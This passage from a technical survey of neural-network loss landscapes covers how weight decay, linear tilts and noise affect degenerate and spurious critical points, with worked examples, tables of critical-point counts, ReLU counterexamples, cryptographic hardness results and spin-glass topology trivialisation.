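where the coefficients λⱼ are small, positive and random. A critical point with no zero weights satisfies λⱼ = −∂ⱼL(w)/wⱼ for every j, where ∂ⱼL is the derivative of L with respect to wⱼ. This formula defines a map from weights to coefficients, and its derivative is singular exactly where the Hessian of the penalised loss is singular. By Sard's theorem, almost every choice of coefficients leaves only non-degenerate critical points of this kind.

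If some weights are zero at a critical point, the proof by Mehta and colleagues shows only that the point is non-degenerate with respect to the other weights. The proof is easy to complete, because the coefficients of the zero weights do not affect where the critical point lies. They only add to diagonal entries of its Hessian, which is non-singular for almost every choice of coefficients. Bottman, Cooper and Lerario (2023), in *How regularization affects the geometry of loss functions*, prove the full statement for any network with a smooth activation function.

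Ordinary weight decay, with one coefficient λ for all weights, does not isolate all critical points. Rotating a hidden layer changes neither the weight decay term nor the loss of a linear network. Bottman and colleagues show that when the hidden layers are wide enough, the global minima still form continuous families. The zero eigenvalues along these families come from symmetry alone and are harmless. For non-linear smooth activations and enough data, Bottman and colleagues conjecture that ordinary weight decay leaves only non-degenerate critical points.

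### Computing every critical point

Once the critical points are isolated, one can compute all of them for small networks. Setting the gradient to zero gives a system of polynomial equations, which can be solved by homotopy continuation. This method starts from a simpler system with known solutions, gradually deforms it into the original system, and tracks each solution as it changes. Over the complex numbers this finds all isolated solutions, and the real ones are the critical points of the loss.

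Mehta and colleagues drew inputs and labels from a standard Gaussian and penalty coefficients from intervals such as [0, 1]. They solved 1,000 random problems per setting. Bharadwaj and Hoşten (2023), in *Complex Critical Points of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, added architectures, with 100 problems each. The table shows some of the counts. Its fourth column gives the classical upper bound, which is the product of the degrees of the equations.

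| Layer widths, input to output | Training examples | Weights | Upper bound | Complex solutions | Most real solutions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 8 | 6,561 | 33 | 9 | Mehta and colleagues |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 to 20 | 8 | 6,561 | 225 | 29 | Mehta and colleagues |
| 3, 2, 3 | 5 | 12 | 531,441 | 2,537 | 73 | Mehta and colleagues |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 12 | 244,140,625 | 641 | 65 | Mehta and colleagues |
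| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 125 | 17 | 9 | Bharadwaj and Hoşten |
| 1, 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 15 | about 30 billion | 977 | 232 | Bharadwaj and Hoşten |

In all 13,000 problems with one hidden layer and one training example, every local minimum was global. Mehta and colleagues found spurious minima in some of another 15,000 problems, which had more examples or a second hidden layer. The problem they print has three inputs, one hidden layer of two units, three outputs and five training examples. It has four local minima with a loss of 7.137 and four with a loss of 7.168, and the minima in each group differ only in the signs of their weights.

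Unequal penalty coefficients can create minima like these out of a flat set. Take one hidden unit with two inputs and two outputs, and let the target be the identity matrix. If a holds the input weights and b the output weights, the loss is ½‖baᵀ − I‖². It has its minimum, ½, wherever baᵀ = uuᵀ for a unit vector u, and all directions of u are equally good. Now add the penalty

(ε/2)(a₁² + 4a₂² + 5b₁² + b₂²)

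with a small ε. For a given u, the best scaling of a against b costs

ε√((u₁² + 4u₂²)(5u₁² + u₂²)).

This is 2ε at u = (0, 1) and about 2.24ε at u = (1, 0), but it rises to 2.74ε in between. The point at u = (1, 0) is therefore a spurious local minimum for every small ε. It is harmless because its original loss is nearly optimal. In the printed instance, the gap between the two groups is also small, at 0.4%, although the penalty was not small and had coefficients of up to 0.92.

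### Weight decay turns the origin into a trap

With three or more matrices, a penalty can do much more harm at the origin, for the same reason as in quadratic networks with trained output weights. The unpenalised loss has no second-order terms there, so any positive penalty coefficients make the origin a non-degenerate local minimum. This minimum is spurious whenever other weights have a lower penalised loss.

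With two matrices, the output is second order in the weights, so the loss has negative curvature at the origin, which a small penalty cannot cancel. The same is true of networks with quadratic activation and fixed output weights, where Du and Lee's random quadratic term works. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022) describes this difference between one hidden layer and several, and concludes that common initialisation methods are not enough to make training easy in general.

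In the three-weight example, weight decay gives

½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² + (λ/2)‖w‖².

For λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.5 at the origin and 0.15 at (1, 1, 1). One global minimum is near (0.964, 0.964, 0.964), where the loss is 0.145, and changing the signs of two weights gives three more. There are also four strict saddles, where every weight has an absolute value of about 0.1. With the origin, this makes nine critical points, the most real solutions that Bharadwaj and Hoşten found for this network.

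The unpenalised loss has no counterpart to these four saddles. *How regularization affects the critical points in linear networks* (2017) had already reported that regularisation can create saddles. Here, the way out of the basin around the origin leads over them. The loss at these saddles is only about λ³/2 = 0.0005 higher than at the origin, but gradient descent with small steps does not increase the loss, so it cannot cross them. If all three weights start with absolute values slightly below λ, it always ends at the origin. Without the penalty, it would reach a global minimum from almost all of these starting points.

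Increasing λ does not help, because the origin is the global minimum of the penalised loss when λ exceeds 0.397 and the only critical point when λ exceeds 0.472.

Removing degeneracy and making a landscape benign are therefore different aims. A penalty can also leave degeneracy in place while keeping the landscape benign. Bottman and colleagues study a penalty on the product of the squared norms of all layers, which in this example is λ(w₁w₂w₃)². The origin stays degenerate, but the penalized loss still depends only on the product w₁w₂w₃ and is convex in it, so every local minimum remains global.

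### Adding a linear tilt

Suppose we instead subtract a·w from the unpenalised loss, for a small random vector a. There are no critical points near the origin if a₁a₂a₃ is positive, and two if it is negative, both strict saddles. For a = (−α, −α, −α), they lie near (√α, √α, √α) and its negative. The Hessian eigenvalues are about −2√α, √α and √α at the first, and have the opposite signs at the second.

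The tilt thus removes the degenerate saddle without creating a minimum in its place. But the surface w₁w₂w₃ = 1 extends to infinity, so the tilted loss is unbounded below and any local minimum is spurious. When a₁a₂a₃ is negative, the loss has such a minimum near this surface.

Weight decay makes the loss bounded below again, so we can try both terms together. Writing w = λu and a = λ²b, the loss near the origin is

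½ + λ³(½‖u‖² − u₁u₂u₃ − b·u)

up to much smaller terms. What matters is therefore the size of the tilt relative to λ². If b is small, the spurious minimum survives near u = b. If b is large, it disappears. At a second-order point, each 2 × 2 block on the diagonal of the Hessian must have a non-negative determinant, which here means that every |uᵢ| is at most 1. Setting the gradient to zero gives b₁ = u₁ − u₂u₃ and similar equations for b₂ and b₃, so every |bᵢ| is at most 2. The spurious minimum is therefore gone as soon as one entry of a exceeds about 2λ² in absolute value.

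It disappears earlier for some tilts. If all entries of a are equal and positive, λ²/4 is enough, which is 0.0025 for λ = 0.1.

When λ = 0.001 and the entries of a are drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 10⁻⁵, the spurious minimum near the origin remains with probability at most about 0.4%. Otherwise, the only second-order points are the four minima near the surface w₁w₂w₃ = 1. The tilt makes their values slightly unequal, so three of them are technically spurious, but the original loss is below 10⁻⁶ at all four. With a standard deviation of 10⁻⁸, the spurious minimum near the origin remains, and the original loss there is about 0.5.

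Syre, the randomly centred weight decay of Ziyin and colleagues, combines the two terms in this way. Its penalty (λ/2)‖w + θ₀‖² contains the tilt a = −λθ₀. In this example, the trap therefore disappears if any entry of θ₀ exceeds about 2λ in absolute value, or if all entries are equal and below −λ/4. A shift much smaller than λ still breaks the symmetry but leaves a spurious minimum near the origin.

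More layers require a larger tilt. With L layers of one weight each, the entries of a must, by the same scaling, exceed a multiple of λ^((L−1)/(L−2)). This is λ² for three layers, λ^(3/2) for four and close to λ for very deep networks. Without a tilt, adding layers also widens the trap, which captures every starting point with all weights below about λ^(1/(L−2)). For λ = 0.001, this limit is 0.001 with three layers and 0.42 with ten.

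### Partly trained networks can be local minima too

In wider networks, the origin is not the only trap. Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, classify all critical points of

‖W_L ⋯ W₁ − Y‖² + λ₁‖W₁‖² + … + λ_L‖W_L‖²,

which is the loss of a deep linear network with weight decay when the inputs are orthogonal. They exclude only the case in which every layer has a single weight. At each critical point, all the matrices have the same singular values up to scaling, and the problem splits into a separate equation for each singular value of Y.

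For L = 2, every critical point is a global minimum or a strict saddle. For L ≥ 3 and small penalties, there is a local minimum for every r that the layer widths allow, where the network fits the r largest singular values of Y and leaves the others at zero. A critical point that fits a smaller singular value and leaves out a larger one is a strict saddle.

Suppose that Y has singular values 2 and 1, that there are three matrices of sufficient width, and that all coefficients are 0.1. With the loss halved, as in the three-weight example, the local minima have these values:

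- 2.5 when the network fits neither singular value;
- 0.73 when it fits only the larger one;
- 0.38 when it fits both, which is the global minimum.

A network can therefore learn the larger singular value and still end up at a spurious minimum, with the smaller one left at zero.

Chen and colleagues also show that saddles without negative curvature remain only if the product λ₁ ⋯ λ_L takes one of finitely many values, which depend on the singular values of Y. In the three-weight example, the corresponding value is λ ≈ 0.472, where the minima and the strict saddles merge. Any other penalty removes the flat saddles, and they conclude that gradient descent from a random start then almost always converges to a local minimum. This minimum may be spurious. By a related result that they cite, the error near it falls by at least a constant factor per step under a mild condition on the layer widths.

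Convergence to a global minimum then depends on where training starts. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) gives global convergence guarantees for gradient descent with weight decay on the problem of recovering a signal from only indirect measurements. With three or more layers, any such guarantee must exclude starting points close to the origin.

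## ReLU networks: perturbing the data, the activations or the weights

Random noise can also be added to the data or the network. Soudry and Carmon (2016), in *No bad local minima*, perturb the training inputs and the activation functions rather than adding a term to the loss. They study the squared loss of networks with one output and *leaky* ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and multiply negative ones by a fixed slope s ≠ 0. For each hidden unit i and training example n, they draw a random factor εᵢₙ before training and multiply the unit's output on that example by it. This resembles dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, but here the factors stay fixed and can be arbitrarily close to 1.

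### The rank argument

Let the network have d₀ inputs, one layer of d₁ hidden units and N training examples. On example n, unit i has the slope aᵢₙ, which is εᵢₙ if its input is positive and sεᵢₙ if it is negative. With input weights wᵢ and output weights vᵢ, the network's output is the sum of vᵢaᵢₙ(wᵢ·xₙ) over all units. As long as no unit receives an input of exactly zero, small changes to the weights leave all the slopes unchanged. Let eₙ be the error on example n. At a local minimum of this kind,

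Σₙ eₙaᵢₙxₙ = 0 for every unit i.

If vᵢ ≠ 0, this follows from setting the derivative with respect to wᵢ to zero. If vᵢ = 0, that derivative is always zero, but changing vᵢ and wᵢ together would lower the loss unless the sum is zero.

These are d₀d₁ linear equations in N unknown errors. If their coefficient matrix has rank N, every error is zero. Column n of this matrix contains all products of a slope and an input on example n. For N ≤ d₀d₁ the matrix has rank N for almost every choice of slopes and inputs, because the determinants of its N × N submatrices are polynomials, and a polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of zero volume. At least one determinant is not zero everywhere, since the matrix has rank N when each example has only one nonzero slope and one nonzero input, and no two examples use the same pair. The slopes depend on the signs of the units' inputs,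 and so on the weights, but there are at most 2^(Nd₁) sign patterns, so the union of the zero-volume sets for all patterns also has zero volume.

Soudry and Carmon conclude that the training error is zero at every differentiable local minimum if N ≤ d₀d₁, where N is the number of training examples, d₀ the input dimension and d₁ the number of hidden units. This holds for any labels, almost every set of inputs and almost every noise draw. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, the result requires at least 77 hidden units, while Du and Lee's theorem on quadratic activation requires 346.

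### The noise changes what the network can fit

Adding a small non-negative term to the loss causes a bounded perturbation bias, but the bias from slope noise has no such bound. For example, suppose a network with one input and two hidden units is fitted to two examples, with inputs 1 and 2 and labels 1 and 0. Without noise, the output on a positive input x is always a multiple cx. The best choice is c = 0.2, which gives a sum of squared errors of 0.8.

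Suppose that noise raises the first unit's slope on the first example from 1 to 1.01 and leaves the other slopes at 1. With input weights of 1 and output weights of 100 and −100, the network outputs 101 − 100 = 1 on the first example and 200 − 200 = 0 on the second, so the error is zero, as the theorem requires. If we remove the noise and keep the weights, the network outputs 0 on both examples and the error is 1, which is worse than the best noiseless network. Smaller noise does not help, because the weights then grow in inverse proportion to it.

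Soudry and Carmon describe the noise as purely a proof device and expect their result to hold without it wherever the coefficient matrix has rank N. Kawaguchi, Huang and Kaelbling (2019), in *Every Local Minimum Value Is the Global Minimum Value of Induced Model*, prove a more general result without noise, for differentiable convex losses and networks with a linear output layer. At any differentiable critical point, the loss equals the best loss of a linear model whose features are the network's derivatives with respect to its weights at that point. This loss is zero if the features can fit any N labels, but no better than that of linear regression if they can represent only linear functions of the input.

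### Deeper networks and numerical tests

With two or more hidden layers, the weights can reduce the rank of the coefficient matrix. When all weights are zero, the matrix is zero too, and the Hessian vanishes as it does at the origin of a deep linear network. Soudry and Carmon therefore also add arbitrarily small noise to all the weights, then train only the last two weight matrices. If the product of the widths of the last two hidden layers is at least N, every differentiable local minimum of this restricted problem has zero error, with probability 1.

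AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets the size condition because it has 4096² ≈ 17 million weights between its last two hidden layers and was trained on 1.2 million images. But the theorem covers only networks with one output. Ordinary training also adjusts all layers at once, so the earlier layers could end up at exceptional values.

In experiments, Soudry and Carmon trained ordinary ReLU networks without noise, with d inputs and d units per hidden layer, on two data sets. One had random inputs and labels, and the other consisted of handwritten digits in two classes. With one hidden layer, the classification error fell to zero once d² exceeded N, as predicted. With two hidden layers, the results matched the prediction less closely. The coefficient matrix had full rank in every run with d² ≥ N, except in some with fewer than about 20 units per layer.

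They also checked whether training ends at differentiable points. In a network with d = 25 and N = 100, they gradually lowered the learning rate after convergence. The units' inputs stayed above 10⁻⁵ in absolute value while the squared error fell to about 10⁻³¹, so the network had reached a differentiable minimum. This was typical, but in some runs a unit's input shrank to 10⁻¹⁶, which suggests convergence to a non-differentiable point.

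### A spurious minimum at a kink

The theorem does not cover local minima at which some unit receives an input of exactly zero, and the noise does not always remove them. Take the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels 0, 1 and 0, and add a second input that is always 1, so that d₀ = 2. With slope s = ½ for negative inputs, two leaky ReLU units σ can fit the labels exactly:

−σ(−3x − 1) − σ(3x − 1).

The network σ((1 + x)/6) + σ((1 − x)/6) outputs ⅓ on all three examples, so its sum of squared errors is ⅔. If noise multiplies the first unit's output by 1.01, 1 and 0.99 on the three examples and leaves the second unit unchanged, there is a local minimum close to these weights, with an error of about 0.66. At this minimum, the first unit's input is exactly zero at x = −1 and the second unit's is exactly zero at x = 1. The width condition holds because N = 3 and d₀d₁ = 4.

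The rank argument fails here because a unit has no single slope at a kink. *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) uses Clarke's standard definition of a critical point for such functions, which requires some weighted average of the gradients on the different sides to be zero. The first unit's slope at x = −1 is 1.01 on one side and 0.505 on the other, so a weighted average can equal 1, which cancels the noise. Similarly, the second unit's slope at x = 1 can average 0.99. The equations then have nearly the same non-zero solution as without noise.

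For small noise, a minimum of this kind exists whenever the ratio of the two units' slopes rises or falls steadily from x = −1 to x = 1. If the noise factors are independent, this happens in a third of draws.

Kinks can matter even more with other losses. Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks*, study the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yŷ), where y is the label (1 or −1) and ŷ the output. As long as no unit and no example's loss crosses its kink, the loss is linear in each layer's weights when the other layers are fixed. Such a function has no local minimum unless it is constant. Every local minimum therefore lies in or next to a flat region, or at a kink away from all flat regions. They prove that minima of the second kind always have positive loss. For leaky ReLUs and almost all data, minima of the first kind have zero loss. If the network can also fit the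 data, every spurious minimum is at a kink, and a theorem about differentiable minima would cover none of them.

### Almost every data set has a spurious minimum

Without slope noise, ReLU networks also have spurious minima at differentiable points. In the example with labels 0, 1 and 0, the network is linear on the data whenever both units receive positive inputs on all three data points. Its error is then at least ⅔, the error of the best straight line. Any weights that meet this condition and reproduce that line are a local minimum, since small changes to them keep all the inputs positive. The minimum is spurious because other weights fit the labels exactly.

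Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie prove a general version of this in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of at least two units, one output and bias terms, trained with the squared loss. The activation has one slope for positive inputs and a different one for negative inputs, as in ReLU and leaky ReLU. If the training inputs are distinct and no linear function fits the labels perfectly, the loss has infinitely many spurious local minima, with the same loss value as linear regression.

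Yun and colleagues show that these minima are spurious by constructing a network with lower loss. They sort the examples by their linear regression predictions and split them into a lower and an upper group. Two hidden units with opposite orientations can shift all predictions in one group up and those in the other down by the same small amount. This lowers the loss to first order if the regression errors in the lower group do not add up to zero. If they add up to zero for every split, a more complicated perturbation lowers the loss.

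Noise in the data cannot remove these minima. With at least d₀ + 2 examples, adding Gaussian noise to the labels rules out a perfect linear fit with probability 1, so the noisy data meet the theorem's main condition. Widening the network does not remove the minima either, because a wide network also has a region of weights in which all units are active on all examples.

Later constructions extend the result to other activations and deeper networks. *Piecewise linear activations substantially shape the loss surfaces of neural networks* (He, Wang and Tao, 2020) covers networks of any depth and most differentiable losses. It allows activations with any number of linear pieces, provided that the slopes on the two sides of at least one kink do not add up to zero. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019) also covers smooth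 activations.

| Activation | Network | Data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | one hidden layer, at least 2 units, one output | distinct inputs, no perfect linear fit | Yun and colleagues |
| piecewise linear | any depth, hidden layers wider than the output | distinct inputs, no perfect linear fit | He and colleagues |
| linear on some interval | any depth, hidden layers wider than the input, able to fit the data | almost all data with N > d₀ + 1 | Ding and colleagues |
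| smooth and curved, such as sigmoid | any depth, at least 2 units in the last hidden layer | almost all inputs with N > d₀²/2 + 3d₀/2, specially chosen labels | Ding and colleagues |
| sigmoid | one hidden layer, one input, at least N units | almost all inputs with N > 5, a set of labels with non-zero volume | Ding and colleagues |

For smooth activations, the result for any depth requires labels that, for given inputs, form a set of zero volume, so noise in the labels might remove the spurious minima. With 784 input dimensions, it also requires N to exceed 308,504, while the standard set of handwritten digits has 60,000 images. For one sigmoid layer, however, the bad labels have non-zero volume, so an adversary can choose labels around which small noise almost never removes the spurious minimum.

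Both results contradict a classical theorem that sigmoid networks with one hidden layer of at least N units have no spurious minima. Ding and colleagues had first tried to extend that theorem. They proved that there are no spurious minima for one or two examples, under suitable conditions on the activation, but the proof failed for three examples, which led them to the counterexample.

### Perturbing the loss instead of the data

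These spurious minima of ReLU networks survive noise in the data even though they are highly degenerate. As long as every unit is active on every example, the loss depends only on the d₀ + 1 coefficients of a linear function, so it is flat in all other directions. He et al. show that for one hidden layer, two-piece activations and a convex loss, the local minima in any region where the activation slopes are fixed form a connected valley and are global minima within that region. Noise in the data changes the best linear function but leaves the valley flat.

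A linear tilt of the loss does slope the valley. Let c be the network's output bias, and let b and v be a hidden unit's bias and output weight. The original loss doesn't change as long as vb + c and the unit's contribution to the linear coefficients stay fixed. Under these constraints, a tilt that includes a nonzero multiple of c becomes a multiple of −vb plus terms that are linear in b. This function has negative curvature along some direction in v and b, so for almost every tilt the region contains no local minimum.

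Ordinary weight decay also works here if the inputs average to zero and there is no penalty on c. At a critical point, the derivative with respect to c is zero, so the errors add up to zero. The derivative with respect to each hidden bias is also zero, and it then follows that the bias itself is zero. Without a bias, the input to a unit's ReLU averages to zero over the examples, so it cannot be positive on all of them.

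Neither argument shows that the whole landscape becomes benign. Gradient descent can leave the region and then stop at a kink, as in the example with slope noise, and non-degenerate spurious minima outside the region persist under any sufficiently small change to the loss.

### How common the bad regions are

A network can have spurious minima that training rarely reaches. If each of 100 hidden units is independently active on all examples with probability 0.1 at initialization, the network starts in the fully active region with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. *Exponentially vanishing sub-optimal local minima in multilayer neural networks* (2017) shows, under additional assumptions, that with high probability the regions containing differentiable minima with many misclassified examples have an exponentially small total volume relative to the regions containing global minima.

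*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues, 2023) counts regions without adding noise to the slopes. It describes each region by a table of zeros and ones that records which units are active on which examples. A random table is very likely to give the coefficient matrix full rank, because a random d × d matrix of zeros and ones is singular with probability at most about 2^(−d/2). Therefore, if N ≤ d₀d₁ and d₁ is at least a constant times log(N/(qd₀)), then for almost every data set, all but a fraction q of the tables describe regions with no bad differentiable critical point where the output weights are non-zero.

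Most tables do not correspond to any weights, which weakens this result. With 1,000 examples and 10 inputs, a single unit can produce only about 5 × 10²¹ of the 10³⁰¹ possible rows. All the regions that actually occur could therefore be among the exceptions. If d₀ ≥ N, every table does occur, but then a linear function already fits almost every data set.

For one-dimensional inputs and networks with bias terms, Karhadkar and colleagues count only nonempty regions and also cover minima at kinks. They show that all but a fraction q of these regions have no bad minima, which requires a width of order N·log(N/q). For data that are sufficiently spread out, they also prove bounds that measure regions by volume instead of counting them. Counts and volumes are only indirect evidence about training, since gradient descent does not choose a region at random.

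### One or two extra units

With Gaussian inputs and infinitely many examples, adding a few units can help more than adding noise. In *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) train a sum of n ReLU units to match a teacher network of k units with orthonormal weight vectors. Earlier experiments by Safran and Shamir had found that gradient descent often gets stuck at spurious minima when n = k. This happened much less often with n = k + 1, and never with n = k + 2 in tests up to n = 20.

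Safran and colleagues prove that splitting one unit into two can turn a spurious minimum into a saddle. The proof assumes a condition on the lengths of the weight vectors, which they checked numerically. Replacing a unit with weights w by two units with weights w/2 leaves the output unchanged. Changing their weights to w/2 + u and w/2 − u, for a short vector u, raises the total output on inputs for which exactly one of the two units is active and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. These inputs form a thin band around the plane w·x = 0. If the network's output was too low on average in that band, the loss falls. Both the width of the band and the rise in output are proportional to ‖u‖, so the decrease in loss is second-order in ‖u‖, which gives negative curvature.

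With finitely many examples, a thin enough band contains none of them unless the unit is exactly at a kink. When the band is empty, splitting the unit has no such effect, which is consistent with the spurious minima that Yun and colleagues find at every width.

Extra units also change the landscape around the global minima. When n = k, the Hessian at every global minimum has eigenvalues of at least ¼ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.09, so the loss is strongly convex nearby. When n > k, every differentiable global minimum has points of negative curvature arbitrarily close to it. Convergence proofs that rely on local convexity therefore no longer apply, even though training succeeds more often.

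### Learning can stay hard after smoothing

Results from cryptography suggest a limit on what any training method can achieve. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, study a problem in the style of Spielman and Teng. An adversary chooses the weights and biases of a ReLU network, and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ then perturbs each one. The learner receives standard Gaussian inputs labelled by the perturbed network. With probability at least ¾, it must find a function whose expected squared error on new inputs is at most a given tolerance. Its running time may be polynomial in the network's size, the bound on its weights, 1/τ and the inverse of the tolerance.

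The noise here perturbs the network that produces the labels and adds no term to the learner's loss. The learner can use any algorithm and return any function, including one that is not a neural network. Daniely and colleagues prove that, if local pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient learner exists for networks with three ReLU layers, counting the output layer.

A *local pseudorandom generator* stretches a secret string of n random bits into n^s bits. It computes each output bit by applying a fixed rule to k of the secret bits, at positions that are random but public, where k does not grow with n. The assumption is that for every s > 1, there is some k and some rule for which no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the output from truly random bits with an advantage above ⅓.

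To prove the theorem, Daniely and colleagues build a network whose weights contain the secret string. Given an input that encodes k positions, the network computes the corresponding output bit. An efficient learner could train on some of the bits and predict the others, which is impossible if the bits are truly random. It would therefore distinguish the network's output bits from truly random ones.

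To handle Gaussian inputs, the proof reads a coordinate as 0 if it falls below a threshold, which happens with probability 1/n, and as 1 otherwise. An input encodes k positions if each of k blocks of n coordinates contains exactly one 0. This happens with probability about e^(−k), so a constant fraction of the examples is informative. Without noise, the units that determine the bit either all receive inputs of at most −1 or include one that receives at least 2. The proof chooses τ so small that, with high probability, noise in the weights changes each of these inputs by at most ½. The same units then stay off or on, so the computed bits don't change. The theorem therefore rules out algorithms that work for every noise level in time polynomial in 1/τ, but it does not show that the problem remains hard when the noise is large.

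The noise also makes the weight matrices non-degenerate with high probability, so learning remains hard even if the smallest singular value of every weight matrix is at least 1 over a polynomial in the number of inputs.

No one has proved the assumption, and a proof would imply P ≠ NP. In 2023, Daniely and colleagues reported that a candidate whose rule combines an exclusive-or with a majority vote was secure against all known attacks. Breaking this candidate alone would not refute the assumption, which only requires that some secure rule exists for each s.

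The theorem is compatible with the zero training error in Soudry and Carmon's result. Their networks have at least as many weights as examples, so they can memorise the training labels without predicting the labels of new inputs. With many more examples than weights, and with bounded weights, a low training error implies a low error on new inputs. An algorithm that efficiently minimised the training loss in this case would therefore be an efficient learner.

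This also limits what a small random term in the loss could achieve. For semidefinite programs, Cifuentes and Moitra showed that after a random perturbation an algorithm finds nearly optimal points in polynomial time. If the assumption holds, no comparable theorem can cover every training problem with a three-layer ReLU network and many more examples than weights. A perturbation might still make such a landscape benign with probability 1, but then finding a nearly optimal point would take more than polynomial time.

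Smoothing does make some shallower networks easy to learn. Daniely and colleagues cite a 2021 algorithm by Awasthi and colleagues that learns networks with one hidden ReLU layer, including bias terms, from Gaussian inputs in polynomial time. The weight matrix must be non-degenerate, which adding small random noise ensures with high probability. The algorithm uses tensor decomposition instead of gradient descent on a training loss. The Gaussian inputs also matter. Under the same cryptographic assumption, Daniely and colleagues prove that two-layer networks, again with a ReLU at the output, are hard to learn when the inputs are random strings of zeros and ones with added Gaussian noise, even with noise added to the weights.

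## Spin-glass losses and perturbations that are not small

A small tilt only shifts a non-degenerate bad minimum, as with the one-variable well near x = 1, but a large enough tilt removes it. An exact formula gives how large the tilt must be for spherical spin glasses, a class of random losses from statistical physics. Around 2015 some researchers used these losses to model neural networks, and two of them turned the formula into a training method.

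### A random polynomial on a sphere

The *pure p-spin model* is the random function

H(x) = n^(−(p−1)/2) Σ J_{i₁…i_p} x_{i₁}⋯x_{i_p},

where the sum runs over all choices of p indices from 1 to n, the coefficients J are independent standard Gaussians, and x lies on the sphere of radius √n. With this scaling, the minimum of H is proportional to n. Physicists devised such models for disordered magnetic alloys called spin glasses, in which each xᵢ stands for the spin of one atom. Subag (2026), in *Geometry of spherical spin glasses*, treats them as canonical examples of smooth random functions in high dimensions.

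For p ≥ 3, the number of critical points grows exponentially with n. With p = 3 and n = 1,000, the expected number is about 10¹⁵⁰, of which roughly half a million are local minima. The global minimum is close to −1.657n, and nearly all local minima are within 1.5% of it, with values below −1.633n. But Subag reports that the lowest ones are almost orthogonal to each other. Their Hessians have eigenvalues between about 0.07 and 9.9, so these minima are non-degenerate and a small tilt does not remove them.

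The connection to neural networks comes from writing a ReLU network's output as a sum over paths from the inputs to the output. Each active path contributes its input times the product of the weights along it, which gives a polynomial in the weights whose degree is the number of layers. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014) obtains the p-spin model from this sum by assuming, among other things, that paths behave independently and that the weights lie on a sphere. According to *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016), the spin glass was appealing for its layered structure, in which minima and saddles with few descending directions lie near the global optimum. If real losses had this structure, it would hardly matter which local minimum training found.

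Few researchers now take the model literally. In a real network, all the coefficients come from the same training data, and the set of active paths changes with the weights. In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), Baskerville, Keating and colleagues extend the link beyond ReLU but say that it rests on "very strong assumptions". *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) reports that later work has stopped deriving explicit links and uses spin glasses as a tractable setting for studying gradient descent in high dimensions.

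### Counting critical points

The main tool for counting critical points is the Kac–Rice formula, which Fyodorov (2013), in *High-Dimensional Random Fields and Random Matrix Theory*, builds up from one variable. The critical points of a random function f are the zeros of f′, and their expected number in an interval is

∫ E[|f″(x)| given f′(x) = 0] · q_x(0) dx,

where q_x is the probability density of f′(x). The factor |f″(x)| is needed because a steep f′ spends only a short stretch of x near zero, so the density alone would undercount steep crossings.

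In n variables, the gradient replaces f′ and the absolute value of the Hessian's determinant replaces |f″|. The p-spin model looks statistically the same at every point of the sphere, so it is enough to evaluate the formula at one point. There, each component of the gradient along the sphere is Gaussian with variance p. The Hessian is a symmetric Gaussian matrix with entries of variance p(p − 1)/n, shifted by a random multiple of the identity. Random matrix theory gives the expected determinant, and the expected number of critical points grows like

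(p(p − 1)/p)^(n/2) = (p − 1)^(n/2).

Now subtract a linear term a·x, where the entries of a are independent Gaussians with standard deviation ν. Physicists call a an external field. Like any tilt, it leaves the variance of the Hessian's entries unchanged, but it raises the variance of each gradient component to p + ν². The growth factor becomes p(p − 1)/(p + ν²), which falls to 1 at the critical strength

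ν_c = √(p(p − 2)).

For p = 3, ν_c = √3 ≈ 1.73 when the coefficients J have standard deviation 1. If their standard deviation is J₀ instead, ν_c is multiplied by J₀. Physicists call the disappearance of almost all critical points *topology trivialisation*.

### Two critical points above the threshold

For p = 2, ν_c is zero, so a field of any fixed strength leaves only two critical points when n is large. Fyodorov and Le Doussal (2013), in *Topology trivialization and large deviations for the minimum*, explain this with a short calculation. The loss is −½xᵀMx − a·x for a random symmetric matrix M, and its critical points on the sphere satisfy (tI − M)x = a for some number t. If λⱼ are the eigenvalues of M and aⱼ the components of a along its eigenvectors, the condition ‖x‖² = n becomes

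Σⱼ aⱼ²/(t − λⱼ)² = n.

Without a field there are 2n critical points, two for each eigenvector. The eigenvalues fill an interval with gaps of order 1/n, so between two neighbours the left-hand side is at least of order ν²n². Once ν is much larger than n^(−1/2), this bound exceeds n, so most gaps contain no solution. The gaps at the ends of the interval are wider, of order n^(−2/3), so a few solutions remain there until ν is of order n^(−1/6). For larger ν, only two solutions remain, one on each side of the interval, and they are the minimum and maximum of the loss. For a million variables, n^(−1/2) is 0.001 and n^(−1/6) is 0.1.

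For general p, *Triviality of the geometry of mixed p-spin spherical Hamiltonians with external field* (Belius, Černý and colleagues, 2021) proves that above the threshold there are exactly two critical points with probability tending to 1. The field is a fixed vector of length h√n, and the critical h is again √(p(p − 2)). The paper also covers sums of p-spin models with different p. The proof shows that the expected number of critical points tends to 2. Every smooth function on a sphere has at least a minimum and a maximum, so further critical points must be very unlikely.

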